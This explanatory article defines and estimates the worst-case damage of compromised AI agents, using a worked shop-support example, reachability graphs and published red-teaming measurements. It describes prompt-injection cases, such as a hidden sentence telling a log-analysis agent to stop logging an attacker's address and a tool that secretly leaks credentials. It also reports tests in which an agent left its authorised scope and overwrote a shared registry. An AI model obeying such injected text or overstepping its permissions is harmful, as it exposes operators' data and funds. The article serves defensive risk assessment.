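# Blast radius of AI agents: defining and estimating the worst-case damage of a compromised or misbehaving agent

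## What blast radius means for an AI agent

The blast radius of an AI agent is the damage it could do once its actions no longer serve its operator. The cause, called a compromise here, may be an attack, an error or the agent's own aims. Estimating the blast radius means assuming a compromise has happened and working out how far the harm could spread, under stated assumptions about how long the agent runs before someone stops it, which systems count, and what an adversary knows and can do. Companies now connect language models to mailboxes, payment systems and customer databases, and they have to decide beforehand which of those connections to allow.

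### Agents, tools and credentials

An agent is a language model that uses tools, in repeated steps, to carry out a task. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a record, sending an email or running a command. In the loop that *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes, the model reads its context and proposes an action, other software executes the action, and the result joins the context for the next step. The model chooses each action as it goes instead of following a sequence written in advance, and the material it works through may include web pages and emails from strangers.

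Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that let an agent into other systems. Those systems generally check whether a credential is valid, not whether anyone still has a reason to use it. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* gives the example of a finance agent whose owner has left the company. The agent's access stays active, so it can keep reading vendors' bank details, and every request looks legitimate.

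Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to connected agents. Each tool comes with a text description for the model to read, but the server's code determines what the tool does, and outsiders often cannot inspect that code. In figures that appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the vendor Ox Security reported that 67% of MCP servers in its data ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the deployed code.

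In delegation, one agent passes a task to another, along with some of its authority. The second agent may also hold its own credentials. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security, another vendor, found such agents in its customers' systems. The first agent receives output that it had no permission to produce itself, without gaining any permissions. A list of one agent's own credentials can therefore understate its reach.

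Prompt injection makes an agent's blast radius a pressing concern. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A Check Point engineer quoted in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* describes a company that used agents to search its security logs for signs of intrusion. Attackers put a sentence in a free-text field of their web requests telling the agent to stop logging the attackers' address for ten minutes, and it did.

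### A shop's support agent

An invented example makes the terms concrete. A shop runs a support agent that answers customers' emails, with three tools.

| Tool | What the agent can do with it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | Read customer records; the shop holds 40,000 | 30 lookups a minute |
| Refund | Pay back up to $200 at a time | 30 refunds a minute |
| Email | Write to any address | No stated limit |

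According to its description, the lookup tool returns one record, but the server behind it accepts any filter and can return all 40,000. If the agent went wrong, a person would stop it after 20 minutes. The shop assumes that each leaked record costs it $10.

A single call with a broad filter exposes 40,000 records, while someone who trusts the description would expect 600, from 30 lookups a minute for 20 minutes. The larger number follows from the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything that its credentials, tools and surroundings let it do, regardless of how they are described. The agent can also send the records outside the shop with its email tool. Reading records and emailing customers are each fairly harmless alone, but together the two permissions make a data leak possible. Muruaga makes the general point that an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external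 email can leak the documents without breaking any single rule.

### From explosives to cloud services

In the study of explosives, blast radius is the distance from a detonation within which the blast does damage. Software engineers borrowed the term for failures in large online services. Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, builds its infrastructure in separate regions, each divided into availability zones meant to fail independently. Its engineers split some services further into cells, each a complete copy of the service that serves a fraction of the customers. With ten equal cells, a bad software update that goes out to one cell first can hurt about a tenth of the customers. Cells limit in advance how many customers a bad update can affect, but they don't make bad updates less likely.

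Engineers at Netflix developed chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running service to test whether the rest keeps working. One of its published principles is "minimize blast radius". Because the experiments run on live traffic, engineers expose few users at first and keep a way to abort. The damage depends on both how far a fault can spread and how soon someone stops it.

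*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies cloud engineers' vocabulary to agents that write and run code. A failure domain is the set of things that one fault can take down together. In a database incident that Jarmak analyses, the live data and the recovery data were in the same failure domain. Jarmak concludes that an agent's blast radius follows from its effective capabilities, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of them.

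The analogy with cloud failures is imperfect because an attacker can steer a hijacked agent toward the most valuable thing it can reach, whereas a server fault is undirected. Mild failures in the past are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be mild.

### Attack surface, success rate and risk

Writers on agent security use the term blast radius loosely and tend to confuse it with three related ideas. Attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can get in. For the shop agent, it includes every email that a stranger can send to the support address. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Risk combines likelihood with damage, most simply by multiplying them, and blast radius is only the damage part.

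*How to prioritize AI agent security* shows how easily blast radius can be confused with attack surface. Under the heading of blast radius, it lists what the agent can read and write, how long its credentials last and which systems it can affect, but also whether outsiders can talk to the agent, which the article itself connects to attack surface. All of these belong in a security review, but putting an agent behind a staff login gives attackers fewer ways in without reducing the damage a successful attack can do.

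The Arrakis data illustrate both blast radius and attack surface in the same agents. About 76% of the enabled agents that the company examined had not run for 60 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections, so disuse had not reduced their blast radius. An unsigned request from outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of these dormant agents, which adds to the attack surface. Some dormant agents may run only once every three months, as the article notes, and the sample consists of a security vendor's own customers.

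Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides another example of success rate changing while blast radius stays the same. Reflection AI tested eleven models on simulated office tasks with one fixed attack message planted in a tool's output. On the first of its two test sets, the attack worked between 0% and 43.4% of the time, depending on the model. Reflection AI then added a short policy to the prompt telling the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. For the most vulnerable model, Inkling 1T, the rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, but the agent's tools and access did not change. If the shop added the same policy, successful attacks would become rarer, but each would still reach 40,000 records.

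### How often injection still succeeds

One large public measurement comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people attack AI systems to expose weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on 464 participants who made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Each of 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as triaging email or fixing a bug, and let the attacker write one piece of outside text that the agent would read. The participants found 8,648 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

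In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is better for estimating damage, because telling the user about a leak does not undo it.

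A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. That argument is fair for access but less convincing for skill, because the rates average beginners' attempts with experts'. When the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks across all the models, 53% worked against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

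Newer models do better, though unevenly. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a later set from the same arena, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a number of tries:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
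| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and its own models came out ahead. The figures also show that scaling up a one-attempt success rate as if attempts were independent can overestimate the risk. Under that assumption, a rate of *p* per attempt would give 1 − (1 − *p*)^15 within fifteen attempts, or about 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the measured figure is 20%. Presumably nearly all attacks fail in some scenarios, while a few attempts are enough in others, so repeating a failed attack helps less than the formula implies.

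Attackers who adapt succeed more often than those who use a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also let Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a similar gap on small models that researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH had trained to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the team had picked because they were known weak spots.

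In the best result so far, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's full safeguards on, across 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. The result, which The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, comes from the developer's own test of one product against one set of attacks. Reflection AI rightly cautions that the zeros in its own tables mean only that no attack succeeded in those episodes, and don't show what would happen with other attacks or environments. Buyers also can't count on progress with each release. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark in which 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

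### Why practitioners assume compromise

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) welcomes the improvement but maintains that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved. The five security practitioners Clubic interviewed agreed that no model is infallible and that companies have to build protection around it. These are judgements rather than proofs, but the measurements don't contradict them.

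An agent that handles outside content may read thousands of items a day, as Dziemian and colleagues note, and an attacker can try again with little effort. Muruaga advises designers to assume breach, which means expecting some component to be compromised and limiting what it can do when that happens. For example, an agent with no way to send data out cannot leak documents, whatever an attacker writes into its context.

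An agent can misbehave without an attacker. Gray Swan tested Reflection AI's Beam model on tasks that it could complete honestly or by crossing a declared line. When Beam could finish a hacking exercise only by leaving the authorised scope, it did so in 4 of 5 episodes. When it could unblock a task only by overwriting a shared package registry, it did so in 3 of 5. Nobody had injected any text, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this. However, five episodes are very few, and the testers deliberately built in the temptation.

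Blast radius assumes the agent is already compromised, so the shop must also estimate how likely that is before deciding whether the agent is worth running or how much to spend on a model that resists injection better. The shop can still use blast radius alone to see what a change in permissions achieves. If it configures its server to refuse any filter that matches more than one record, a hijacked agent can read at most 600 records in 20 minutes, whichever model it runs and however persuasive the email is.

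## Choosing a definition: reach, span, expected harm or loss

Blocking broad filters cuts the number of customer records that the shop's agent could expose from 40,000 to 600. Under some published definitions, this would not change the agent's blast radius. Some researchers count the resources an agent can reach, others measure how far apart those resources are in the organisation, and others weight each harm by its probability. The result may be a set, a distance, a score or a sum of money, so two careful assessments of the same agent may not be comparable.

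### The reachable set

An agent's reachable set contains all the resources and effects it can get to, directly or through a chain of steps. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, use reach as one of three terms in a risk score for a single action:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

The formula's scope term represents blast radius. The graph-based methods that Shi and colleagues list for it include every resource the agent can reach in a permission graph, which links identities to the resources they may use. The score does not account for likelihood. The formula uses only the highest of its three terms, so an action that is merely irreversible can score as high as one that also exposes secrets and affects the whole company.

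Shi and colleagues also give a reason for counting what an agent can reach instead of predicting what it will do. No algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Someone could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and takes the forbidden action only if the program finishes. Predicting what that agent will do would require deciding whether the program ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. The proof concerns arbitrary agents with unlimited running time, so it doesn't prevent the shop from bounding what one agent can do with three tools in 20 minutes.

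Muruaga narrows the reachable set with a budget. An administrator gives each resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, and gives each session a ceiling. Actions use up the ceiling as the session goes on. At any moment, the agent's maximal blast radius is the set of

permitted resources *r* with blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling − amount already used

Muruaga proves that this set cannot grow when one agent delegates to another, provided each agent inherits what earlier ones have already spent.

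The formula compares each resource separately with the whole remaining budget, so the blast radius shows what the agent could do next, not everything it could do in one session. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a customer record with personal data has 0.72 and sending an external email has 0.78. With a ceiling of 1.0, both are in the blast radius at the start of a session, but doing both would take 1.50. After the agent has read one record, only 0.28 remains and the email no longer fits. The ceiling itself limits total damage, if software outside the model enforces it and the scores are sound.

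The result also depends on what the administrator registers as one resource. If the shop registers each customer record separately, with a score of 0.72, the agent can read one record and then has to stop. If it registers the whole customer database as one resource and scores it 0.88, as Muruaga suggests for a production database, one unfiltered lookup fits within the ceiling and exposes all 40,000 records.

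An assessor can give each resource a weight and add up the weights. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) defines the impact of a stolen credential as the total weight of the services an attacker can reach from it. A credential that opens three services with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would score 1.0. This sum treats each service as either lost or safe, so permission to read a few entries in a service counts as much as permission to delete everything in it.

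A reachable set is a good starting point for deciding which connections to remove, but a list of resources leaves out how fast the agent can act and what its permissions allow in combination. The shop's list would include the customer database and the email tool without showing that together they make a leak possible.

### Span across the organisation

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks at pairs of actions. The company first draws its systems as a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, departments and teams, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. The "compositional blast radius" of actions *a* and *b* is

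*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2, taken from the more sensitive of the two resources. A resource inherits the sensitivity labels of the units above it. If both actions concern the same resource, the distance is zero.

Parisel works through an example company in which the pairs that set the benchmark values have a multiplier of 1.75:

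| Smallest unit containing both resources | *D* | Distance before multiplier | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Operations division | 1 | 1/8 | 0.219 |
| Finance department | 2 | 1/32 | 0.055 |
| Controls team in Finance | 3 | 1/128 | 0.014 |

Span is meant to identify agents whose authority is spread too widely. One agent in the example can write audit evidence in the Operations division and read legal holds in the Corporate division. Its span is 0.875, well over the example's limit of 0.5 for a single agent. A reviewer who checked each permission separately might approve both.

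Span is a poor estimate of damage, and Parisel states that it does not measure how severe an operation is. Two actions on the same database have distance zero, even if one reads the data and the other deletes it. By design, position in the tree also affects span more than sensitivity does, because each level changes the distance by a factor of four, while the sensitivity multiplier can at most double it. Two resources with no sensitivity label, one in Operations and one in Corporate, have a span of 0.5. The wire transfers and settlement notes in the example's Treasury team have a span of only 0.014, although they would presumably be more attractive to a thief.

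For the shop, blocking broad filters cuts the number of exposed records by 98.5% but does not change the tree, so the span stays the same. Redrawing the organisation chart could change the span without changing any permissions.

### Expected harm

An expected-harm score multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds the results. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use one in GuardedAct, a system that checks repairs proposed by a language model when an online application fails. Such applications consist of many small services that call one another, so restarting one can disrupt others. GuardedAct tries each proposed repair on a simulated copy of the application and computes

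*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum runs over every service *s* within three steps of the repaired one in the map of which services depend on which. The weight *w* is the service's traffic, scaled to between 0 and 1, and *p* is the estimated probability that repair *a* will degrade the service. Take three services:

| Service | Weight | Probability of degradation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
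| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

The score is 0.40, while the worst case, in which all three services degrade, scores 1.0 and has a 5% probability if the services fail independently. An operator who approves hundreds of routine repairs can reasonably use 0.40, because outcomes average out over that many repairs. An attacker in control of the agent would look for the action that degrades all three services, so the 5% would no longer apply.

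In GuardedAct, *p* is the share of the 60 simulated seconds after a repair that a service spends degraded. The simulator counts a service as degraded while its 99th-percentile response time is more than 50% above the level before the repair, or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. A *p* of 0.5 therefore means that the service was degraded for 30 seconds in a simulation, not that it had an even chance of failure.

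A further formula decides whether the repair may run without a person's approval:

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident, and *r* measures how easily someone can undo that type of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration. By default, repairs that score 0.6 or more run automatically. Keeping reversibility out of *B* lets an operator see the damage and the chance of undoing it as separate numbers. But combining them this way means that a return to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90, because *B* can never exceed *B*max, so it always runs, however large its blast radius. If the model proposes only one repair, *B* equals *B*max and the size of the blast radius has no effect on the score.

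The system nevertheless worked well in 500 trials that Cai and colleagues ran with five kinds of fault in a benchmark social network application. GuardedAct restored service in 87.4% of trials, compared with 64.0% when repairs from a model of roughly GPT-4's level ran unchecked. The share of previously healthy services that a repair degraded fell from 25.6% to 5.2%, but 35% of actions had to be sent to a person. The trials show that the score helps in choosing between repairs. They are weaker evidence of its accuracy, because Cai and colleagues compared outcomes with and without GuardedAct rather than comparing predicted blast radii with the degradation that followed. Cai and colleagues also assume that the map of dependencies is complete, and a service missing from the map adds nothing to *B*.

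For a team without a simulator, a language model's forecast is weak evidence that an action has no side effects. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on predicting how a software environment would respond to an action. The models succeeded 43.5% of the time on average when the action changed nothing, but 5.1% of the time when it changed something it did not name, such as when a repair disrupted a neighbouring service. Nearly all the tasks with such indirect effects were long synthetic sequences, so their length may explain part of the drop.

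Some expected-harm figures also average over starting points. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) arranges the probabilities of compromise in a table, with a row for each machine where an attack could start and a column for each machine it could reach. The blast radius estimate is the mean of all the entries. Suppose a network has ten machines, and a breach of the administrator's machine spreads to the other nine, while a breach of any other machine spreads nowhere. Nineteen of the 100 entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the estimate is 19%, although an attacker who starts from the administrator's machine compromises all ten. For a particular agent, the starting point is known, so only its row matters.

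*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* also uses an average in its main formula, which weights the impact of each credential's theft by its probability. The result measures risk and is useful for deciding which credentials to split up first. The paper includes the worst single theft only as a diagnostic.

Comparing agents by their typical results can also favour a different agent than comparing them by their worst results. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) grades hijacks of agents that analyse databases on a scale from BR0, a blocked attack, to BR4, an escape to the host computer. Most hijacks of an agent called DataInterpreter ended at BR0, partly because it often failed to connect to the database. But it also had the largest share of BR4 results among the four systems tested. A buyer who compared typical results might choose DataInterpreter, while one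 worried about losing the host computer probably would not.

### Realised damage and monetary loss

A realised damage score grades what a compromised agent changed during a test, usually by comparing its environment before and after. For example, the score in *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* combines the sensitivity of the affected resources, the impact of the action, how far it spread and the cost of recovery.

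Monetary loss is what the harm would cost the operator, including harms with no obvious price, such as leaked data. Some losses are easy to price. In *TRUSTFALL* (2026), a small simulation project, an agent approved a $62,000 purchase order on forged authority.

Tests measure only the damage that the attempted attacks caused, and worse may be possible. Loss figures let an operator compare a leak with a fraudulent refund, but their accuracy depends on the assumed prices.

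### Assumptions to state with the figure

Any of these definitions can give very different figures for the same agent, depending on the adversary, the boundary, the time allowed, the baseline for measuring change and how recovery is treated.

The damage may come from a random fault, an injected instruction or a full compromise. A fault might make the shop's agent refund the wrong customer. An attacker who injects an instruction can try to steer the model, but the model still chooses each call and may refuse or make mistakes. In a full compromise, the attacker chooses every call and its details. Muruaga assumes an attacker who can fully control one agent or tool server for a session and learn from which actions fail, but who can't break into the software that enforces permissions or forge its signatures. An estimate based on these assumptions does not hold if the attacker has stolen the signing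 keys.

The boundary determines whose harm counts and how far from the agent to keep counting. Cai and colleagues stop after three steps because effects beyond that contributed less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study. That cut-off is sensible for typical repairs, but it does not limit the damage a deliberate attack could do. Harm can also come from outsiders' reactions. Shi and colleagues describe reports from December 2025 about the Doubao AI phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its user. When users asked it to buy tickets quickly, it tapped so fast that services such as WeChat and Alipay took it for a bot and froze the users' accounts. A list of the agent's permissions would have included tapping the screen, but would not have shown that users could lose access to a payment account.

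Time matters because, with many tools, an agent can do more harm the longer it runs. The usual measure is containment time, from the first harmful action until someone stops the agent. Muruaga instead tracks prohibited combinations of actions within each session. Muruaga acknowledges that an attack got past the proposed controls by reading data in one session and sending it out in another. If the shop's agent opened a new session for every email, it could go through many sessions in 20 minutes. Harm may also continue after the agent has stopped. Some of the host escapes in *Data Agents Under Attack* could leave behind scheduled jobs that kept triggering the attacker's actions.

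The baseline is the state against which an assessor measures change. Cai and colleagues compare degradation with the moment just before a repair, when the application is already failing, but judge recovery against response times before the incident began. A service that is already down can hardly get worse, so a repair that keeps it down adds little to *B*. The shop also has to choose a baseline for refunds. Every refund is a loss if the baseline is the shop's bank balance before the compromise, but refunds that customers were owed don't count if the baseline is what a healthy agent would have paid out in the same 20 minutes.

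Finally, the assessor must state whether the figure is for damage before or after recovery. A figure after recovery is smaller, but it is valid only if the means of recovery survive the same compromise. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path. Some harm remains even after a perfect restoration. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of agents that cause damage in only some runs, classes certain changes as irreversible even though anyone could have changed the data back. It does so because the agent had bypassed a required authorisation, which restoring the data could not undo. It is safer to report the damage before recovery and to state separately how much of it a tested procedure could reverse.

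### A definition for the shop's agent

The shop's agent reads email from strangers, and the shop has no evidence about what an attacker would choose to do with it. It therefore makes sense to assume a full compromise and leave probabilities out. Counting records and refunds separately also keeps the uncertain price of $10 a record out of the definition, and the shop can apply that price afterwards. Its definition could read:

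> The support agent's blast radius is the most customer records it could send outside the shop, and the most money it could pay out in refunds, in the 20 minutes after its first harmful action, if an attacker chose every call to its three tools. We count from the state of our records and accounts at the start of those 20 minutes. We include every refund and deduct nothing for money or data we might recover. We cover the customer database, the refund system and outgoing email. We leave out what recipients do with the records, any other harm from the agent's emails, and attacks on the software that enforces the tools' limits.

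With the shop's current settings, the agent could leak at most 40,000 records and issue at most 600 refunds, worth up to $120,000. If the shop blocks broad filters, the agent could leak at most 600 records, but the limit on refunds stays the same. These limits hold if the stated assumptions do. If a person took 30 minutes to stop the agent instead of 20, the refunds could reach $180,000. The leak could still not exceed 40,000 records under the current settings, because the shop has no more, but with broad filters blocked it could grow from 600 records to 900.

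## Estimating from permissions before the agent runs

The shop arrived at 40,000 records and 600 refunds by reading its settings, without running the agent. A figure computed from configuration and permissions alone is a static estimate. An assessor can produce one before the agent is in use, without guessing which attack somebody will try. The assessor first lists everything the agent can use, then builds a graph of what each step makes possible, computes everything reachable in that graph, marks the harmful combinations of actions, and records the assumptions.

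### Listing what the agent can use

The list has to capture the agent's effective permissions. It should include the tools in the agent's prompt, the range of arguments each tool accepts, the agent's credentials, the network routes open to it, and any services that will act on its behalf, which are easy to overlook. Jarmak describes an agent that cannot delete a backup directly but could take on a backup administrator's role, edit an access policy, retrieve a stored administrator's token, or ask a helper service with wide permissions to delete it. An assessor therefore has to check what further credentials each credential can be used to obtain.

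In the database incident that Jarmak analyses, one credential worked on both the production data and the backups, so the agent needed no extra permission to delete the backups. Jarmak's direct evidence on this point is two practitioners' accounts, which show that the failure happens but not how often.

Software can help list what cloud credentials allow. Zelkova, for example, translates Amazon Web Services access policies into logical formulas that a solver can check. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), analysers of this kind can find rules that conflict or can never apply. They cannot determine whether a valid policy matches what the organisation intended, or what an agent could infer from the data it is allowed to see.

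The range of arguments a tool accepts can matter more than the number of tools. According to its description, the shop's lookup tool returns one record, but the server behind it accepts any filter. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the description and code of MCP tools diverged in 10% to 13% of cases. It gives the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast, as described, but also reads a credentials file and sends the contents out in a web request header. The model receives only the description, so every ordinary question about the weather leaks the credentials.

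Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, rank the evidence an assessor can gather about a tool:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Description and documentation | What the supplier says the tool does | The supplier may omit things |
| Trace of operating system calls | File, network and process activity | Cannot tell a normal connection from a leak |
| Run in a mock environment | Effects that occurred in the run | Misses behaviour that the run did not trigger |
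| Source code | Hidden or conditional behaviour | Costly, and often unavailable |

They tested their system on 16 tools, eight of them malicious versions of real ones. It judged 88% of the tools correctly using the first three kinds of evidence. Adding source code revealed more high-risk behaviour but also made the system block more harmless tools that had broad capabilities. Blocking harmless tools is a drawback when deciding which tools to admit, but a blast radius estimate should count their broad capabilities in full, because a hijacked agent could use them even if the supplier is honest.

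### One coding agent's inventory

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) shows how much a quick look at a tool list can mislead. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available to it in one session and sort the tools by their effects. The agent found 143 tools. It could see 43 at the start of the session and load the other 100 by running a search.

| Effect | Tools visible at the start | Tools loaded later | Reachable through the shell |
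|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Start a process | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Change the code repository | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Read secrets in the environment | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Change an external service | 12 | 28 | No |
| Publish something | 1 | 9 | No |
| Reach a person | 7 | 4 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | 0 | No |
| Act at a future time | 4 | 1 | No |

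A reviewer would see only 30% of the tools at the start of the session, but those tools could already produce all ten classes of effect. Takashita attributes this to the shell, a tool that runs whatever command the agent types. The counts support that explanation for four classes, because the shell was the only tool visible at the start that could start a process, reach the network, change the repository or read secrets. Other visible tools could produce the remaining six.

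The shell also makes banning tools by name less effective. For each of ten effects, Takashita removed every tool with that effect except the shell, and five of the effects remained reachable. The other five did not, because they needed a credential that the shell lacked, such as an identity for sending messages. Removing only the shell eliminated one effect, reading secrets. To cut off network access, an operator would have had to remove both the shell and the six network tools that the agent could load later.

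The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, so any effect that a description omitted is missing from the table. Takashita calls the result a reading rather than an audit and published the full record so that others could dispute it. The result covers one session in one environment and doesn't account for permission prompts that might have stopped individual calls. The classes also don't measure quantity, so an agent that can edit one file falls into the same class as one that can overwrite thousands.

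### Building the graph and computing what is reachable

The method for turning such a list into a reachable set comes from network security, where an attack graph shows how an intruder could move from a first foothold to a target. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) produced these graphs with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. An analyst describes the machines, their connections and their known weaknesses, and specifies what an intruder must never achieve. The model checker then finds the sequences of steps that would achieve it. Each point in the graph represents a state of the whole network, so the graph can grow exponentially as machines are added.

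*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) works with separate facts instead of whole states. A typical rule in such a system would be that if an attacker can run code on machine A, and A can reach a vulnerable service on machine B, the attacker can run code on B. The program applies its rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. It never withdraws a fact, so it does not have to consider the same facts in every possible order. For a fixed set of rules, the work grows polynomially with the size of the network.

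Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, point out that attack graphs describe fixed networks and computers, whereas an agent decides its sequence of calls as it runs. A static estimate can deal with this by assuming that the agent may call any tool, in any order, with any argument the tool accepts. If *R*₀ is what the agent can do at the start, each further round adds everything that some rule permits:

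*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ ∪ {effects that the rules allow, given *R*ᵢ}

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, and the result is called the closure. With a finite list of possible facts it must stop, because every round before the last adds at least one. For the shop's agent it takes three rounds:

| Round | What becomes possible | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Calling the lookup, refund and email tools | The agent's credentials |
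| 1 | Reading all 40,000 records | Lookup |
| 1 | Paying out refunds | Refund |
| 1 | Sending text to any address | Email |
| 2 | Sending all 40,000 records outside the shop | Lookup and email |
| 3 | Nothing new | |

The leak appears only in the second round because it needs two results from the first.

Santra and colleagues' system, ACaM, computes a closure of this kind from an agent's source code. Its graph contains the tools and the channels that carry data between them, such as files, network calls and shared memory. In one example, a news tool stores its access token in memory that it shares with other tools, and a second tool sends everything in that memory to a server that keeps the user's preferences. Neither tool is dangerous alone, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it. Ordinary program analysis tends to miss this because the tools don't call each other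 and are linked only when the model calls one and then the other.

ACaM labels each channel public, internal or secret and carries the labels through the graph until no label changes. A language model helps with the initial labels but can only raise them, so its mistakes can cause false alarms but cannot downgrade a channel that the fixed rules marked secret. When ACaM cannot resolve a piece of code, it marks the code as unknown instead of safe.

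In 43 real agents, ACaM found 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials, and the team confirmed by hand that each path existed in the code. It also found about 1,800 other paths of medium to high impact, which only a separate AI agent checked. The team wrote working exploits for ten of the serious findings, so we don't know how easily an attacker could use most of the paths. ACaM reads Python source and does not cover tools that run on someone else's server.

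An assessor can also work backwards from the harm. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) introduces AgentSecGraph and a test collection of 67 agent repositories. AgentSecGraph starts from each sensitive operation in the code and gathers what that operation depends on. This approach suits an assessor who already knows which few effects would be intolerable.

### Why static estimates err on the high side

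The closure is easy to compute when the list of facts is finite. It is harder to compute when the agent can create new accounts, tokens or tools, each with its own rights.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem in general form. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might act on. Each cell lists rights, such as read or write. Commands check that certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or remove rows and columns. The "safety" question is whether a user or program could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object. They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every such system. Their proof sets up the table to imitate a general-purpose computer, so that the right appears exactly when the computer's program finishes. No algorithm can determine,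 for every program, whether it will finish.

The safety question remains undecidable even when commands can't take rights away, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides. It is decidable under some restrictions, such as when each command carries out a single basic operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper. The errors were in its treatment of those single-operation systems and of a second version of the safety question, and the main result stands.

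Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the system's size, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts. Their take-grant model uses a graph to show which rights each party holds over others. A party with the "take" right over another can acquire that party's rights, and a party with the "grant" right over another can give it their own. The model also allows new parties, but its rules are so limited that the existing connections determine whether a right can spread.

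An assessor can make the same simplification for an agent that can issue access tokens, using one entry in the graph to represent every token it might create. That entry includes every right that any of the tokens could carry. The graph then stays finite and misses none of those rights, although it may include combinations of rights that no real token has.

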